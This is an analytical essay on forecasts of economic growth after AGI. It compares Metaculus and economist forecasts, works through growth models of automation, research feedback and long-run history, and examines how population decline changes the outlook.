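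A 19% chance that growth averages at least 30% over five years and a 58% chance that it reaches 30% in at least one of fifteen years can both be right, because the first condition is much harder to meet. An economy that grows by 3%, 6%, 12%, 22% and 35% in the five years after AGI meets the second condition, although its growth averages only 15% a year.

The two answers are compatible. An economy can't average more than 30% growth without at least one year above 30%, so the chance of such a year in the first five must be at least 19%. If it is exactly 19%, the hazard is 4.1% a year in those five years and has to rise to 6.4% a year over the next ten for the cumulative probability to reach 58%, which is a plausible increase.

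Differences in wording could also affect the answers. One question's period begins with "human-level" AI and the other's with AGI. If forecasters think human-level AI is the more demanding standard, the 15 years start later, when more of the economy has had time to adapt. The number of respondents also differs, with 174 people answering one question and 32 answering the other.

A third question, on when world GDP will first be 25% above its previous peak, is a harder test. In one set of Metaculus answers, the median was 4.2 years after AGI and the upper quartile was 15.0 years, which implies a 75% chance of 25% growth by 15 years after AGI. That is consistent with a 58% chance of 30% growth, because 25% is a lower threshold and booms before AGI also count.

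The more recent median of 3.35 years may be compatible with median growth of 8% or 9% over the first five years, because the two medians needn't describe the same future. If growth reached 25% in about half of all futures and stayed there for at least two years, with 3% in the other years, average growth in that half would be 11.3% or more. The fitted curves give a 41% to 45% chance of an average that high, which is slightly less than half. Booms that end before AGI arrives could account for the difference.

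The constant hazard does not fit the forecasts. Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that 30% growth would happen by December 2035, with or without AGI. Even if AGI had a 50% chance of existing by the end of 2030, a constant hazard would give only about a 13% chance of such growth by December 2035, plus a few percentage points for AGI that arrives later. The forecasts agree better if a boom is most likely soon after AGI. For example, a 40% chance in the first five years means an annual hazard of 9.7% in those years and 3.5% in the following ten. If the boom then lasts until the end of the window, average output rises 16-fold, compared with 12-fold under a constant hazard.

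So the forecasts are roughly consistent with each other, but this is weak evidence that they are right. The same few dozen enthusiasts could have answered several of the questions, and their answers could agree even if their view of AI is wrong.

### The missing tail of the economists' forecasts

The conversion is much less certain for the economists. Karger and colleagues used a bell curve, but many other curves also fit the economists' median percentiles for the late 2040s under rapid progress (1.0%, 3.5% and 7.0%).

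The table compares a bell curve with two alternatives, a skewed curve and a power law. The skewed curve is a lognormal shifted left so that it passes through all three percentiles. The power law replaces only the top tenth of the distribution, with P(growth > x) = 10% × (7/x)², so doubling x cuts the probability of exceeding it to a quarter.

| Curve | Growth above 10% | Growth above 15% | Growth above 30% |
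|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 0.3% | 1 in 2 million | Practically zero |
| Skewed curve | 1.7% | 0.07% | 1 in 18 million |
| Power law | 4.9% | 2.2% | 0.5% |

The curves give similar probabilities for ordinary growth, but their probabilities for explosive growth differ by many orders of magnitude. The 90th percentile shows only that the chance of growth above 30% is at most 10%. Any smaller estimate derived from these percentiles depends mostly on which curve is assumed.

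Using the power law instead of the bell curve also raises average growth by about 0.6 percentage points, because the mean of the top tenth rises from 7.6% to 14%. This 0.6-point difference is more than half of what the median economist expects rapid AI progress to add.

Pooling the economists' distributions also fattens the tail, raising the 90th percentile from 7.0% to 8.4%. But Karger and colleagues warn that pooling can produce poorly calibrated forecasts even if each individual forecast is well calibrated. The simplest remedy would be to ask economists directly for the chance that growth exceeds 15% or 30%, instead of guessing it from the shape of a curve.

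### Forecasting levels first

Moll and Imas think people often choose growth rates without realising how much they imply. They recommend first asking how much richer we will be in, say, 15 years, and then calculating the growth rate:

g = M^(1/T) − 1

where M is how many times larger income will be and T is the number of years. An economy that becomes twice as rich in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year. One that becomes ten times as rich grows by 16.6%, and it would be a hundred times as rich after another 15 years.

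Moll and Imas also collect growth forecasts by people close to the AI industry, which look very different as levels:

| Growth forecast | Size of the economy after 15 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|
| Moll and Imas's baseline, 4–5% | 1.8–2.1 |
| Dario Amodei, 10–15% | 4.2–8.1 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner in *Situational Awareness*, 30% | 51 |
| One doubling every year, 100% | 32,768 |

The last row is their reading of a post by Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. That reading seems uncharitable, because we can calculate a growth rate from a number of doublings only if we know how long they take. Two doublings over the decade would require growth of 14.9% a year, and three would require 23.1%.

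Moll and Imas add that growth is unlikely to jump overnight, so it has to be faster later to reach the same level. If growth stays at 2% a year for five years, becoming twice as rich within 15 years takes growth of 6.1% a year over the remaining ten, and becoming ten times as rich takes 24.7%. A forecaster who starts from levels can therefore predict a later boom that isn't visible in the average growth rate for the whole period.

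They expect that most people would give much lower growth forecasts if asked about levels rather than growth rates. They could well be right, but lower answers aren't necessarily better. Thinking in levels helps people who say "15%" because it sounds small but would never predict an eightfold rise in income. Benjamin Jones applied a similar check to Davidson's study, pointing out that 30% annual growth would multiply incomes a thousandfold in a generation.

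Asking how large the economy will be after 15 years could mislead people who have good reasons for expecting a particular growth rate but are bad at compounding. O'Neill and colleagues point out that people tend to expect change to be linear even when it is exponential. Suppose someone believes, from a sound analysis of how quickly machines can build more machines, that growth will be 30% a year. If they add up the yearly increases instead of compounding them, they will say that the economy will be 5.5 times as large after 15 years. Converting this to an annual rate gives only 12%. If they believed growth would be 10% a year, the same mistake would give 6.3%.

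Multiples that seem absurdly large can also happen. Growth of 10% a year for 30 years multiplies output by about 17, and China came close to that after 1978. A forecaster who had rejected that figure because of its size would have been wrong, although China's catch-up growth isn't a precedent for the world as a whole.

Metaculus provides a rough test, because it has asked about levels as well as rates. On Metaculus, the median forecast for world GDP per person five years after AGI was $28,340. Longterm Wiki has a copy of the site's population forecast for the same date, which was 8.79 billion people. Multiplying the two gives world GDP of $249 trillion. The median forecast for the year in which AGI is deployed, on Metaculus (2020), was $166 trillion. Growth over the five years would then be

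(249 / 166)^(1/5) − 1 = 8.5% a year

and another median for income, $30,400, gives 10.0%. When Metaculus asked for the growth rate directly, the median was between about 7.6% and 9.4%. Asking about levels doesn't seem to have lowered the answers at all.

This is far from a proper experiment. Only 15 to 17 people forecast income, and the calculation assumes that both questions use the same kind of dollars. The world economy is more than one and a half times as large at purchasing-power prices as at market exchange rates. If the income forecasts used purchasing-power prices and the GDP forecast used market exchange rates, the same numbers would imply that the economy hardly grows or even shrinks.

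A similar comparison in the economists' survey gives the opposite result. Karger and colleagues asked economists to forecast GDP as a growth rate but median household income as a dollar level. The economists' growth rates imply that GDP in 2050 would be 25% higher with rapid AI progress than in their unconditional forecast, while their income forecast for the same year is only 7% higher ($100,000 against $93,175).

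Much of this gap reflects the forecasters' other economic expectations rather than errors in arithmetic. The economists expect workers to receive 45% of output with rapid progress, compared with 50% in their unconditional forecast. That alone would reduce a 25% gain to about 12.5%. They also expect fewer people to work. Under rapid progress, the AI experts forecast faster growth than the economists but lower household income ($95,000), which suggests that beliefs about inequality explain most of the gap. Trouble with compounding might explain some of the rest, but the survey can't separate the two.

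The meaning of "ten times as rich" is also a problem. The economist Philip Trammell explains that statisticians calculate real growth by weighting the growth in each good's quantity by its share of spending. A good that makes up 20% of spending and grows by 1% adds 0.2% to real consumption. Statisticians chain these growth rates together to get levels, but the levels work well as a measure only under narrow conditions. Everyone must have the same preferences, and if prices don't change, people must keep dividing their spending in the same way as they get richer.

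In the earlier example, the quantity of AI services doubles and their price halves every year. If they make up 20% of spending rather than 5%, real growth is about 15.5% a year, and after 15 years the economy is almost nine times as large, even though nobody has a bigger house. Most people asked to imagine being nine times as rich would think of bigger houses and more holidays, and might well reject the idea.

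Levels-first forecasting is therefore most useful as a check on a growth rate that someone has already given. It would be fairer to show people both their rate and the level it implies, and let them change either one. This check corrects a mistake if people lower their rate because they never meant to predict a ninefold rise, but it probably introduces an error if they lower it only because nine is a large number.

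## How growth models arrive at 30% a year, or at 4%

In some economic models AI raises growth to 30% a year, and in others it adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. The mathematics is quite similar, and the results differ mainly because economists make different assumptions about how much work machines can do, what they cost to build and whether they speed up research.

The lowest estimates multiply the share of tasks affected by AI by the average saving on those tasks. In Acemoglu's estimate, an average saving of about 15% on 4.6% of tasks gives a gain of 0.7% over the decade (0.046 × 0.15 = 0.007), or 0.07 percentage points a year. O'Neill and colleagues convert Acemoglu's estimate for GDP into growth of 2.19% a year for ten years, and Goldman Sachs' into 2.74%, compared with about 2.06% without AI. Neither Acemoglu's estimate nor Goldman Sachs' includes a feedback loop.

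### Machines that pay for more machines

The simplest feedback loop runs through investment. In the fully automated economy, where output is A × K, suppose people invest a share s of output and machines wear out at a rate δ. The economy then grows at

g = s × A − δ

This formula doesn't guarantee fast growth. Korinek and colleagues assume that American capital is worth 3.5 years of output and loses 5% of its value a year, so a dollar of capital produces about 28.6 cents a year. If machines were no more productive than that and people invested a fifth of output, growth would be

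0.2 × 0.286 − 0.05 = 0.7%

Growth of 30% would require each dollar of capital to produce $1.75 a year, so machines would pay for themselves in seven months. Korinek and Suh's 18% growth would require $1.15 in this simple economy, four times what a dollar of capital produces today.

AI workers might be that productive, because a computer that can do a person's job could cost much less than the work is worth. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu work out how cheap AI workers would have to be. Their formula is

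Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

where L now counts AI workers as well as people. Each year, a share f of investment goes into AI workers, which cost c dollars each, and the rest into other capital:

New AI workers = s × f × Y / c

New capital = s × (1 − f) × Y

Technology stays constant. With American figures for capital and the labour force, long-run growth exceeds 30% if c is below $150,000 × s^(10/7). Rearranging this gives

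g ≈ 30% × s × (150,000 / c)^0.7

To estimate c, they assume that an AI worker needs as much computation as a human brain, about 10^15 operations a second or 3 × 10^22 a year. A dollar's worth of hardware performed about 2 × 10^18 operations a year when they wrote, so an AI worker would cost $15,000. Here is how growth depends on that cost:

| Cost of an AI worker | Growth if people invest 20% of output | Growth if people invest 30% |
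|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 6% | 9% |
| $50,000 | 13% | 19% |
| $15,000 | 30% | 45% |
| $5,000 | 65% | 97% |

Western countries have often saved about 20% of output, and several East Asian countries have saved much more. A delay of a few years between paying for AI workers and putting them to work lowers growth only slightly in the model.

The $15,000 is much less certain than the saving rate. If AI needed ten times as much computation as a brain to do the same work, growth would be 6% instead of 30%. The $15,000 also covers only computing and electricity, although many jobs would require a robot as well. But Erdil and Besiroglu assume that hardware prices stay constant, and cheaper hardware would raise growth.

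They also treat depreciation as small compared with 30%, which is doubtful for computer chips. If AI hardware lost 20% of its value a year and other capital 5%, growth in the $15,000 case would be about 15%.

### Machines that do research

AI could also raise A by doing research. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish this from its use in ordinary production, because better technology raises the output of every machine at once. Erdil and Besiroglu describe this second loop with two equations:

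Y = A × K^β

Growth rate of A = constant × I^λ / A^φ

I is investment in research, and λ measures how much faster new ideas arrive when investment rises. φ measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology improves. β would be 1 if doubling the number of machines doubled output.

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that λ/φ is about 0.32 for the United States. Doubling research investment for good would then eventually raise A by 25% (2^0.32 = 1.25). Growth keeps accelerating if

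β + λ/φ > 1

With capital's present share of about 0.4, the sum is only 0.72. Doubling both capital and research then raises output by 65%, so growth slows unless something else, such as the number of human researchers, keeps rising. If machines can do everything and β is 1, the same doubling multiplies output by 2.5, which allows the next doubling to happen faster. Growth accelerates in this way once β exceeds 0.68, so it doesn't require machines to do everything.

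*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) gives a simple example without diminishing returns to research. An economy starts with one unit each of technology and the other inputs, and produces one unit of output. After a generation, investment has doubled both technology and the other inputs, so output is four times as large. Investing those four units brings a larger increase in the next generation, from two units of each to six, and output rises to 36. A generation later, it would reach 1,764.

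Diminishing returns make the acceleration much slower. If β is 1, λ is 1 and φ is 3.1, which fits Bloom's estimate, growth eventually speeds up by about 18% each time output doubles. An economy growing by 10% a year would take about 27 years to reach 30%. In the first years after human-level AI, the cost of AI workers would therefore matter more than their research. Bloom's estimate covers the whole economy, so this could change if AI research has better returns than research in general.

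Taken literally, the equations imply that output becomes infinite on a particular date. The economist Robert Solow mocked models in which output will "exceed any stated bound before Christmas". Roodman replies that an infinity shows where a model stops being accurate. New ideas take time to spread, and an economy with such delays would get very large but never infinite. When he added natural resources that growth could use up, economic output in the model shot up and then collapsed.

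### How the high forecasts developed

Economists have made forecasts of this kind for at least 25 years. In a model Robin Hanson published in 2001, growth rose from 4.3% a year to about 40%, roughly the rate at which computers were improving.

Davidson's 2021 study for Open Philanthropy relied partly on the old feedback loop between ideas and population, which AI could restore, and partly on the finding that many standard growth models produce explosive growth if capital can replace labour. He also argued that, even without a model, 120 years of steady growth shouldn't make us certain that growth won't rise again, because economists don't fully understand why it rose before.

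Davidson also questioned whether constant growth is the default. In most models that try to explain technological progress, growth stays constant only if some parameter has exactly the right value. Growth explodes if the parameter is slightly higher and fades away if it is slightly lower. Davidson put about 75% probability on the explanation that growth has been steady because a rising number of researchers has offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. If so, steady growth depends on conditions that may not last, which makes both an acceleration and a slowdown more plausible.

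Davidson's estimate of at least a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2100 is now partly out of date, because he gave sufficiently advanced AI only a little over a 30% chance of arriving in time. Metaculus' median date for general AI is now 2030. Its criteria are easier to meet than full automation, but few people who accept such a date would put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by 2100 as low as Davidson did. If we raise that chance to 90% and keep his one-in-three chance that explosive growth follows, his estimate becomes about 30%.

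Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even". That estimate allows for the chance that automation never happens, so they must think explosive growth is more likely than not if it does. They added a third argument, that rapid automation could cause a burst of growth even without a lasting feedback loop. For instance, if automation made the economy ten times as large over ten years, growth would average 26% a year and then drop back.

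Erdil and Besiroglu found that standard models consistently predict explosive growth once AI can replace people in most or all tasks. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the models all assume that output can be used to obtain more of every input production needs. Aghion and colleagues had already shown that growth can remain limited even when almost all tasks are automated, if the remaining ones are essential. Erdil and Besiroglu also warn against high confidence, partly because they are applying the models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

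Later models simulate the transition year by year. Korinek and Suh did this in 2024 for the twenty-year automation scenario behind their 18%. In Epoch's 2025 GATE model, spending on computing power raises the share of tasks that AI can do, and the extra output pays for more computing. This loop produces 30% growth by 2035, though Erdil, the model's lead author, doesn't expect that in the United States.

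### How AI's abilities become GDP

Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek and colleagues, uses assumptions that people can compare with data as it arrives. It covers the United States up to 2030. A scenario starts with the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect, how often people use AI for them, and how much more productive it makes the work. Multiplying these by labour's 60% share of income gives the approximate rise in total factor productivity (TFP). In the "substantial" scenario this is

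0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 3.2%

where 0.45 is the logarithm of a 57% productivity gain. GDP rises by 8.3%, more than twice as much, because AI takes over many tasks completely and firms invest in the capital to run it. The capital stock ends up 13.8% larger than it would be without AI.

The table shows the three scenarios, along with the results of a survey of American adults:

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | US adults (median) |
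|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% | 44% |
| How often people use AI for them | 20% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% | 55% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% | 47% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% | +8.6% |
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% | 5.3% |

The growth figures are logarithmic and cover the twelve months to the start of 2030, so 15.4% is 16.6% as an ordinary percentage increase. Growth that fast would win the 2026 wager for MacAskill's side almost four years before the deadline. Even in the extreme scenario, growth averages only 6.9% a year from 2024 to 2030, because nearly all the acceleration comes after 2027.

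Growth of 4% lies about halfway between the modest and substantial scenarios. AI does 4% of all tasks in the modest scenario and 12% in the substantial one, so for growth to reach 4% in 2030, AI would have to do roughly 8%. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of tasks and that people used it for about a tenth of those, or about 1.4% of all tasks. Reaching 8% would require a sixfold increase in three and a half years. The extreme scenario, in which AI does 30% of all tasks, would require a twentyfold increase.

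The 1.4% is uncertain. It combines data on how people use Anthropic's AI, Claude, with a government survey of businesses. Korinek and colleagues call the estimate of affected tasks conservative, partly because it leaves out tasks for which AI is still little used.

### Is the 15% too high or too low?

Most of the growth in the extreme scenario comes from a burst of automation like the one in Erdil and Besiroglu's third argument. In this scenario, AI can affect only cognitive jobs, which make up 62% of employment, and it does almost half of that work by 2030. Once AI does nearly all of that work, growth has to slow unless AI keeps getting better at those tasks or robots replace manual workers. Korinek and colleagues end their scenarios in 2030 largely because they leave out rapid progress in robotics.

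The research loop adds little to growth over such a short period. A GDP gain of 5% pays for about 5% more research, which raises TFP growth from 1% to 1.05% at most. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than without AI. Korinek and colleagues consider this a lower bound, because in their model better ideas don't make AI more capable. They cite another 2026 model, by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, in which AI research produces an explosive acceleration.

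Capital's share of income also stays well below the 68% at which the research loop would take off in Erdil and Besiroglu's equations, rising from 40% to 55% in the extreme scenario. The comparison is rough because their equations use fixed exponents, but it suggests that growth wouldn't necessarily become explosive even if it reached 15% in 2030.

The model may also make capital too easy to obtain. In the extreme scenario, firms need 56% more capital, yet the return to investors rises only from 6.5% to 8.3%. With the values that Chow and colleagues used for the Ramsey rule, consumption growth of 15% would imply a real interest rate of 16%. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model lacks this link between growth and returns, and that adding it could raise returns substantially. When they made capital respond a third as strongly to higher returns, the extreme scenario's GDP gain fell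 from 32% to 21%. With unlimited capital at today's return, the gain was 43%.

Charles Jones, who worked on the scenarios, expects AI to become extremely capable but to raise growth only modestly for a decade or two, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). In Axios's *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek says the next year or two should show how quickly AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are rising.

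### What Americans' beliefs about AI imply for growth

In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a professional, from writing routine emails to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Respondents also estimated how widely people would use AI, how much time it would save, how often it would work alone, and how long a worker who lost a job to AI would take to find another. The survey did not ask them to forecast GDP.

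The researchers converted each answer into a number for the model. The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030. The researchers treated this as 71% of cognitive work, allowing for some work that must happen in person. Cognitive work makes up 62% of employment, so this came to 44% of all work. If a respondent thought AI would halve the time a task takes, the researchers counted that as a productivity gain of 100%. The model then calculated GDP separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered every question about 2030.

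The median result was growth of 5.3%, and the middle half ranged from about 3% to 10%. Members of the public whom Karger and colleagues asked directly about growth expected 2.4% in 2025–29, or 3.5% with rapid AI progress. The two sets of figures cover different periods, and much of the growth in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios comes right at the end. But the gap suggests that many people haven't worked out what their beliefs about AI would mean for the economy.

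Alternatively, the conversion may exaggerate those beliefs. Respondents in cognitive jobs expected AI to be able to do the work that takes up 27% of their hours by 2030, while their answers about the eight tasks implied 71%. Using the lower figure for everyone would cut the median GDP gain from 8.6% to roughly 3%. The lower figure may well be more accurate, because people know their own jobs better than contract law or bookkeeping, although workers could be underestimating how replaceable they are.

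The survey also counted respondents as expecting no change if they thought AI slows work down, because they could stop using it. About 30% of respondents expected no time saving.

### Extrapolating from 12,000 years of growth

Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, ignores the details of AI and asks how growth has changed as the world economy has become larger. Psychologists call this an "outside view", because it relies on how often things have happened before, not on the particulars of the case. In Roodman's model, fitted to estimates of gross world product (GWP) since 10,000 BCE or earlier, an explosion is "all but inevitable", with a median date of 2047. The usual forecast, based on particulars such as slowing population growth and poor countries catching up, is that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less.

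Roodman explains the method in his 2020 essay, which describes an earlier version of the model. The growth rate depends on the size of the economy and on random shocks that represent events such as plagues and wars. Roodman estimated the strength of both effects from historical data, then simulated thousands of possible histories. Actual gross world product mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. Starting from 2019, the median date of the explosion was again 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

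The data for early history are very rough. The series begins with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in total. Until 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so estimates of GWP for that period are mainly estimates of population. Many scholars use the population figures of the historian Colin McEvedy and his co-author, who jokingly acknowledged that they occasionally guessed.

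These errors hardly affect the conclusion that growth accelerated. If the first figure were ten times too high or too low, average growth up to 1820 would be 0.07% or 0.03% a year instead of 0.05%, still far below modern rates. But the errors make it hard to know whether growth rose smoothly or in a few sudden jumps, and a forecast date for the next acceleration depends heavily on which it was.

The economist Ben Garfinkel questioned the smooth version in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, focusing on the claim that the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy. Roodman replied in a comment that growth can explode under a much weaker condition. In his equation,

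growth rate = constant × GWP^B

growth accelerates whenever B is above zero, and he estimates it at about 0.55. Growth then speeds up by 46% each time the economy doubles. This is much faster than the 18% implied by Bloom's estimate of how hard ideas are to find today, even if machines do all the work.

Roodman's own tests are another reason to doubt the date. When he fitted the model only to the data before a given year and used it to predict the next figure, it underestimated growth three times in a row, for 1820, 1870 and 1913, and has overestimated it since 1990. On the curve in his 2020 essay, GWP rises 61-fold between 2037 and the start of 2046, as the time left before 2047 falls from ten years to one. For a curve of this shape, the growth rate is about 1.8 divided by the number of years left. That gives 8.5% for 2026, nearly three times the IMF's forecast of 3.1%.

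The model's near-certainty is also questionable. In the 2020 version, the chance that growth would never explode was 1 in 10^69. Roodman notes that his calculations allow for random events and imprecise estimates, but not for the possibility that the model's structure is wrong.

In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, Benjamin Jones objects that past accelerations look large only as ratios. This objection is weaker against Roodman, who uses the whole series instead of comparing two growth rates. But Roodman's model assumes that a larger economy multiplies the growth rate rather than adding a few points to it, and almost all the evidence for this comes from periods when growth was below 3%.

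Davidson's reply about an economist in 1600 applies here too, so the record can't rule out 30% growth. But the loop between population and ideas that he describes ended around 1880, so there is little reason to expect such growth by 2047 without advanced AI. Roodman considers AI the most plausible way for the old pattern to resume, but the data behind his 2047 date include nothing like AI.

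## How population decline changes the forecast

Since the old feedback loop between population and ideas ended, families have become so small that the world's population will probably start shrinking this century. A shrinking population lowers growth in total output directly, because fewer people work, and perhaps also indirectly, because fewer people come up with ideas. How much either effect matters depends mostly on whether AI can do what the missing people would have done.

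### The arithmetic

GWP growth is only roughly the sum of growth in income per person and population growth. The exact formula is:

total growth = (1 + growth per person) × (1 + population growth) − 1

If the population shrinks by 1% a year, income per person has to grow by 1.30 / 0.99 − 1 = 31.3% for GWP to grow by 30%. Anyone who finds 30% plausible should find 31.3% about as plausible. But the same decline takes a large share of a modest forecast:

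| Growth with a constant population | Growth if the population falls by 1% a year | Growth per person needed to make up the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| 4% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| 30% | 28.7% | 31.3% |

The decline removes about 41% of the growth in the first row, 26% in the second and 4% in the third.

Population growth also accounts for a lot of past economic growth. The world's population grew from about 1.6 billion in 1900 to a little over 8 billion now, or about 1.3% a year. If GWP grew by 3% a year over that time, income per person grew by only about 1.7%. A forecaster who extends the 3% trend to a period of constant population is therefore predicting, perhaps without realizing it, that income per person will grow much faster than it did in the past.

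### When the decline begins

The United Nations (2024) expects the world's population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The population would therefore grow by about 0.4% a year until the peak and then shrink by less than 0.1% a year, which is far less than a 1% annual decline. The UN puts the chance of a peak before 2100 at about 80%, up from 30% a decade earlier, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak*.

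Other demographers expect the peak sooner. *Thoughts on world population day 2026 and what might come next* (2026) cites a study in *The Lancet* that projects a peak of 9.73 billion in 2064. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, think humanity is probably already having too few children to replace itself. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that they expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056. Part of their evidence is that 37 countries recently recorded 9.3% fewer births than the UN had projected. They also point out that the worldwide replacement rate is about 2.2 children per woman, rather than the usual 2.1, because more children die young in poor countries.

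The disagreement matters less for AI forecasts than a gap of thirty years suggests. *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (IMF, 2025) gives a range for 2050 of 8.9 billion to a little over 10 billion people, depending on fertility. From 8.2 billion in 2024, that is annual growth of 0.3% to about 0.8%. So the choice of projection changes a forecast of GWP growth over the next 25 years by at most about half a percentage point a year. If AGI arrives in 2030, a 15-year window ends in 2045, before the population peaks in any of these projections.

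The population has already peaked in 64 countries and territories, according to Our World in Data's *Which countries have already passed peak population*. The projections in *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (2026) show China's population falling from 1,419 million in 2024 to 639 million in 2100, an average decline of just over 1% a year. South Korea's population shrinks slightly faster, while the US population grows by 22%, or about 0.3% a year.

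The world's population would shrink by 1% a year in the long run if women averaged about 1.55 children. Each generation, lasting about thirty years, would be 26% smaller than the one before (1.55 / 2.1 = 0.74). This is plausible, because Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick expect fertility near 1 in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps 1.5 in Northern Europe.

Population after 2100 is much less certain. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) describes projections by the demographer Samir KC. In the central scenario, the population falls by 0.4% a year after 2100, to 4.2 billion in 2300. The other scenarios range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion. In *Long-term population projections* (2023), Spears, Vyas and colleagues calculate that if fertility never recovers, four-fifths of all births that will ever occur have already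 happened.

### Fewer people, fewer ideas

Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, asks what would happen to technology in such a world. In his simplest model everybody works and also has the occasional idea, and ideas arrive at this rate:

Growth rate of A = constant × N^λ / A^β

A is technology and N is the number of people. This equation is Erdil and Besiroglu's research equation with people in place of investment and β in place of φ. As with φ, a higher β means finding new ideas gets harder at a faster rate.

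Technology can grow at a steady rate only if N^λ grows as fast as A^β. If the population grows at a rate n, this gives

long-run growth of technology = λ × n / β

This is the central result of semi-endogenous growth theory, in which lasting growth in incomes requires a growing number of researchers. Bloom's estimates suggest a β of about 3 if λ is 1. A population that grows by 1% a year then supports technology growth of only 0.33% a year, and keeping technology growing at 1% takes 3% more researchers every year. Rich countries have managed something like this for decades by moving a larger share of their people into research, but that share can't exceed 100%.

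If the population shrinks, the formula gives a negative number. Technology doesn't get worse in Jones's model, however, because people don't forget what they know. It keeps improving more and more slowly:

A after t years = A today × [1 + (β × g / λη) × (1 − e^(−ληt))]^(1/β)

Here g is today's growth rate of technology and η is the rate at which the number of researchers falls. As the years pass, the term with e in it shrinks to nothing, which leaves a ceiling. Suppose technology is growing by 1% a year and the number of researchers falls by 0.5% a year. The ceiling is then

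(1 + 0.03 / 0.005)^(1/3) = 7^(1/3) = 1.9

so technology never gets to twice its present level. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet", in which living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes.

The ceiling is a long way off, though. This is how technology would develop with a shrinking, a constant and a growing number of researchers:

| Years from now | Researchers fall by 0.5% a year | Constant number | Researchers grow by 0.5% a year |
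|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.33 | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.70 |
| 200 | 1.69 | 1.91 | 2.24 |
| Eventually | 1.91 | No limit | No limit |

After 50 years, technology is only about 2% lower with a shrinking research workforce than with a constant one, a difference of 0.05 percentage points of growth a year. If technology had kept growing by 1% a year, it would have reached 1.64 times its starting level. Most of the slowdown over the next half-century therefore happens because the number of researchers is no longer rising quickly, whether or not the population falls. This slowdown is a large part of why Davidson took stagnation seriously as well as explosive growth.

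Population decline slows the growth of total output before it slows technological progress. In the example with a falling population, output per person grows by 1% a year at first and total output by 0.5%. After 27 years, growth in output per person has slowed to 0.5% a year and no longer makes up for the loss of people. GWP then peaks about 5% above today's level and starts to fall, even though output per person is still rising.

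Technology would still reach a ceiling if ideas did not get harder to find. With β at zero, the ceiling would be much higher, at e^(0.01 / 0.005), or 7.4 times the present level. A shrinking population also leaves more machines for each person, but this can raise incomes indefinitely only if the population shrinks faster than the machines wear out. Jones puts population decline at perhaps 1% a year or less and depreciation at 3–5% or more, so capital does not help much. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), which uses a later model that includes capital, also finds that faster population growth raises productivity growth when the model's parameters are in their conventional range, but the relationship can reverse outside that range.

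Jones stresses that the result isn't a forecast. New medicines might reduce mortality to zero, or groups with large families might come to make up most of the population. Automation and AI might also produce enough ideas to keep living standards growing with fewer people.

### When AI supplies the researchers

Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, describe the standard prediction as growth that will "stagnate and even come to an end" as population growth slows and turns negative. If AI can do everything a human researcher does, that prediction no longer follows. The n in Jones's formula then stands for growth in the number of AI researchers, which depends on how fast companies build computers. If that number grew by 30% a year, technology would eventually grow by 10% a year with the same λ and β, whatever happened to birth rates.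 (A λ of 1 may be too generous, since many copies of one AI could have the same ideas.)

Full replacement also changes what the 31.3% in the first table means. In an economy that runs without human workers, a smaller population doesn't make 30% growth harder. GWP grows by 30% because machines build more machines. Income per person rises by 31.3% because 1% fewer people share the result.

AI might instead do part of the research and need people for the rest. Suppose that research effort depends on human work and AI work in the way that output depends on labour and capital, with a fixed exponent for each. AI's research capacity grows by 20% a year and the number of human researchers either stays constant or falls by 0.5% a year. With λ at 1 and β at 3, technology eventually grows at these rates:

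| Weight of human work in research | Constant number of people | People fall by 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.67% | 6.67% |
| 50% | 3.33% | 3.25% |
| 90% | 0.67% | 0.52% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Population decline hardly changes the forecast, while the weight given to human work changes it a great deal. A better population projection would therefore be of little help to a forecaster who is unsure whether AI will do half of research or nearly all of it.

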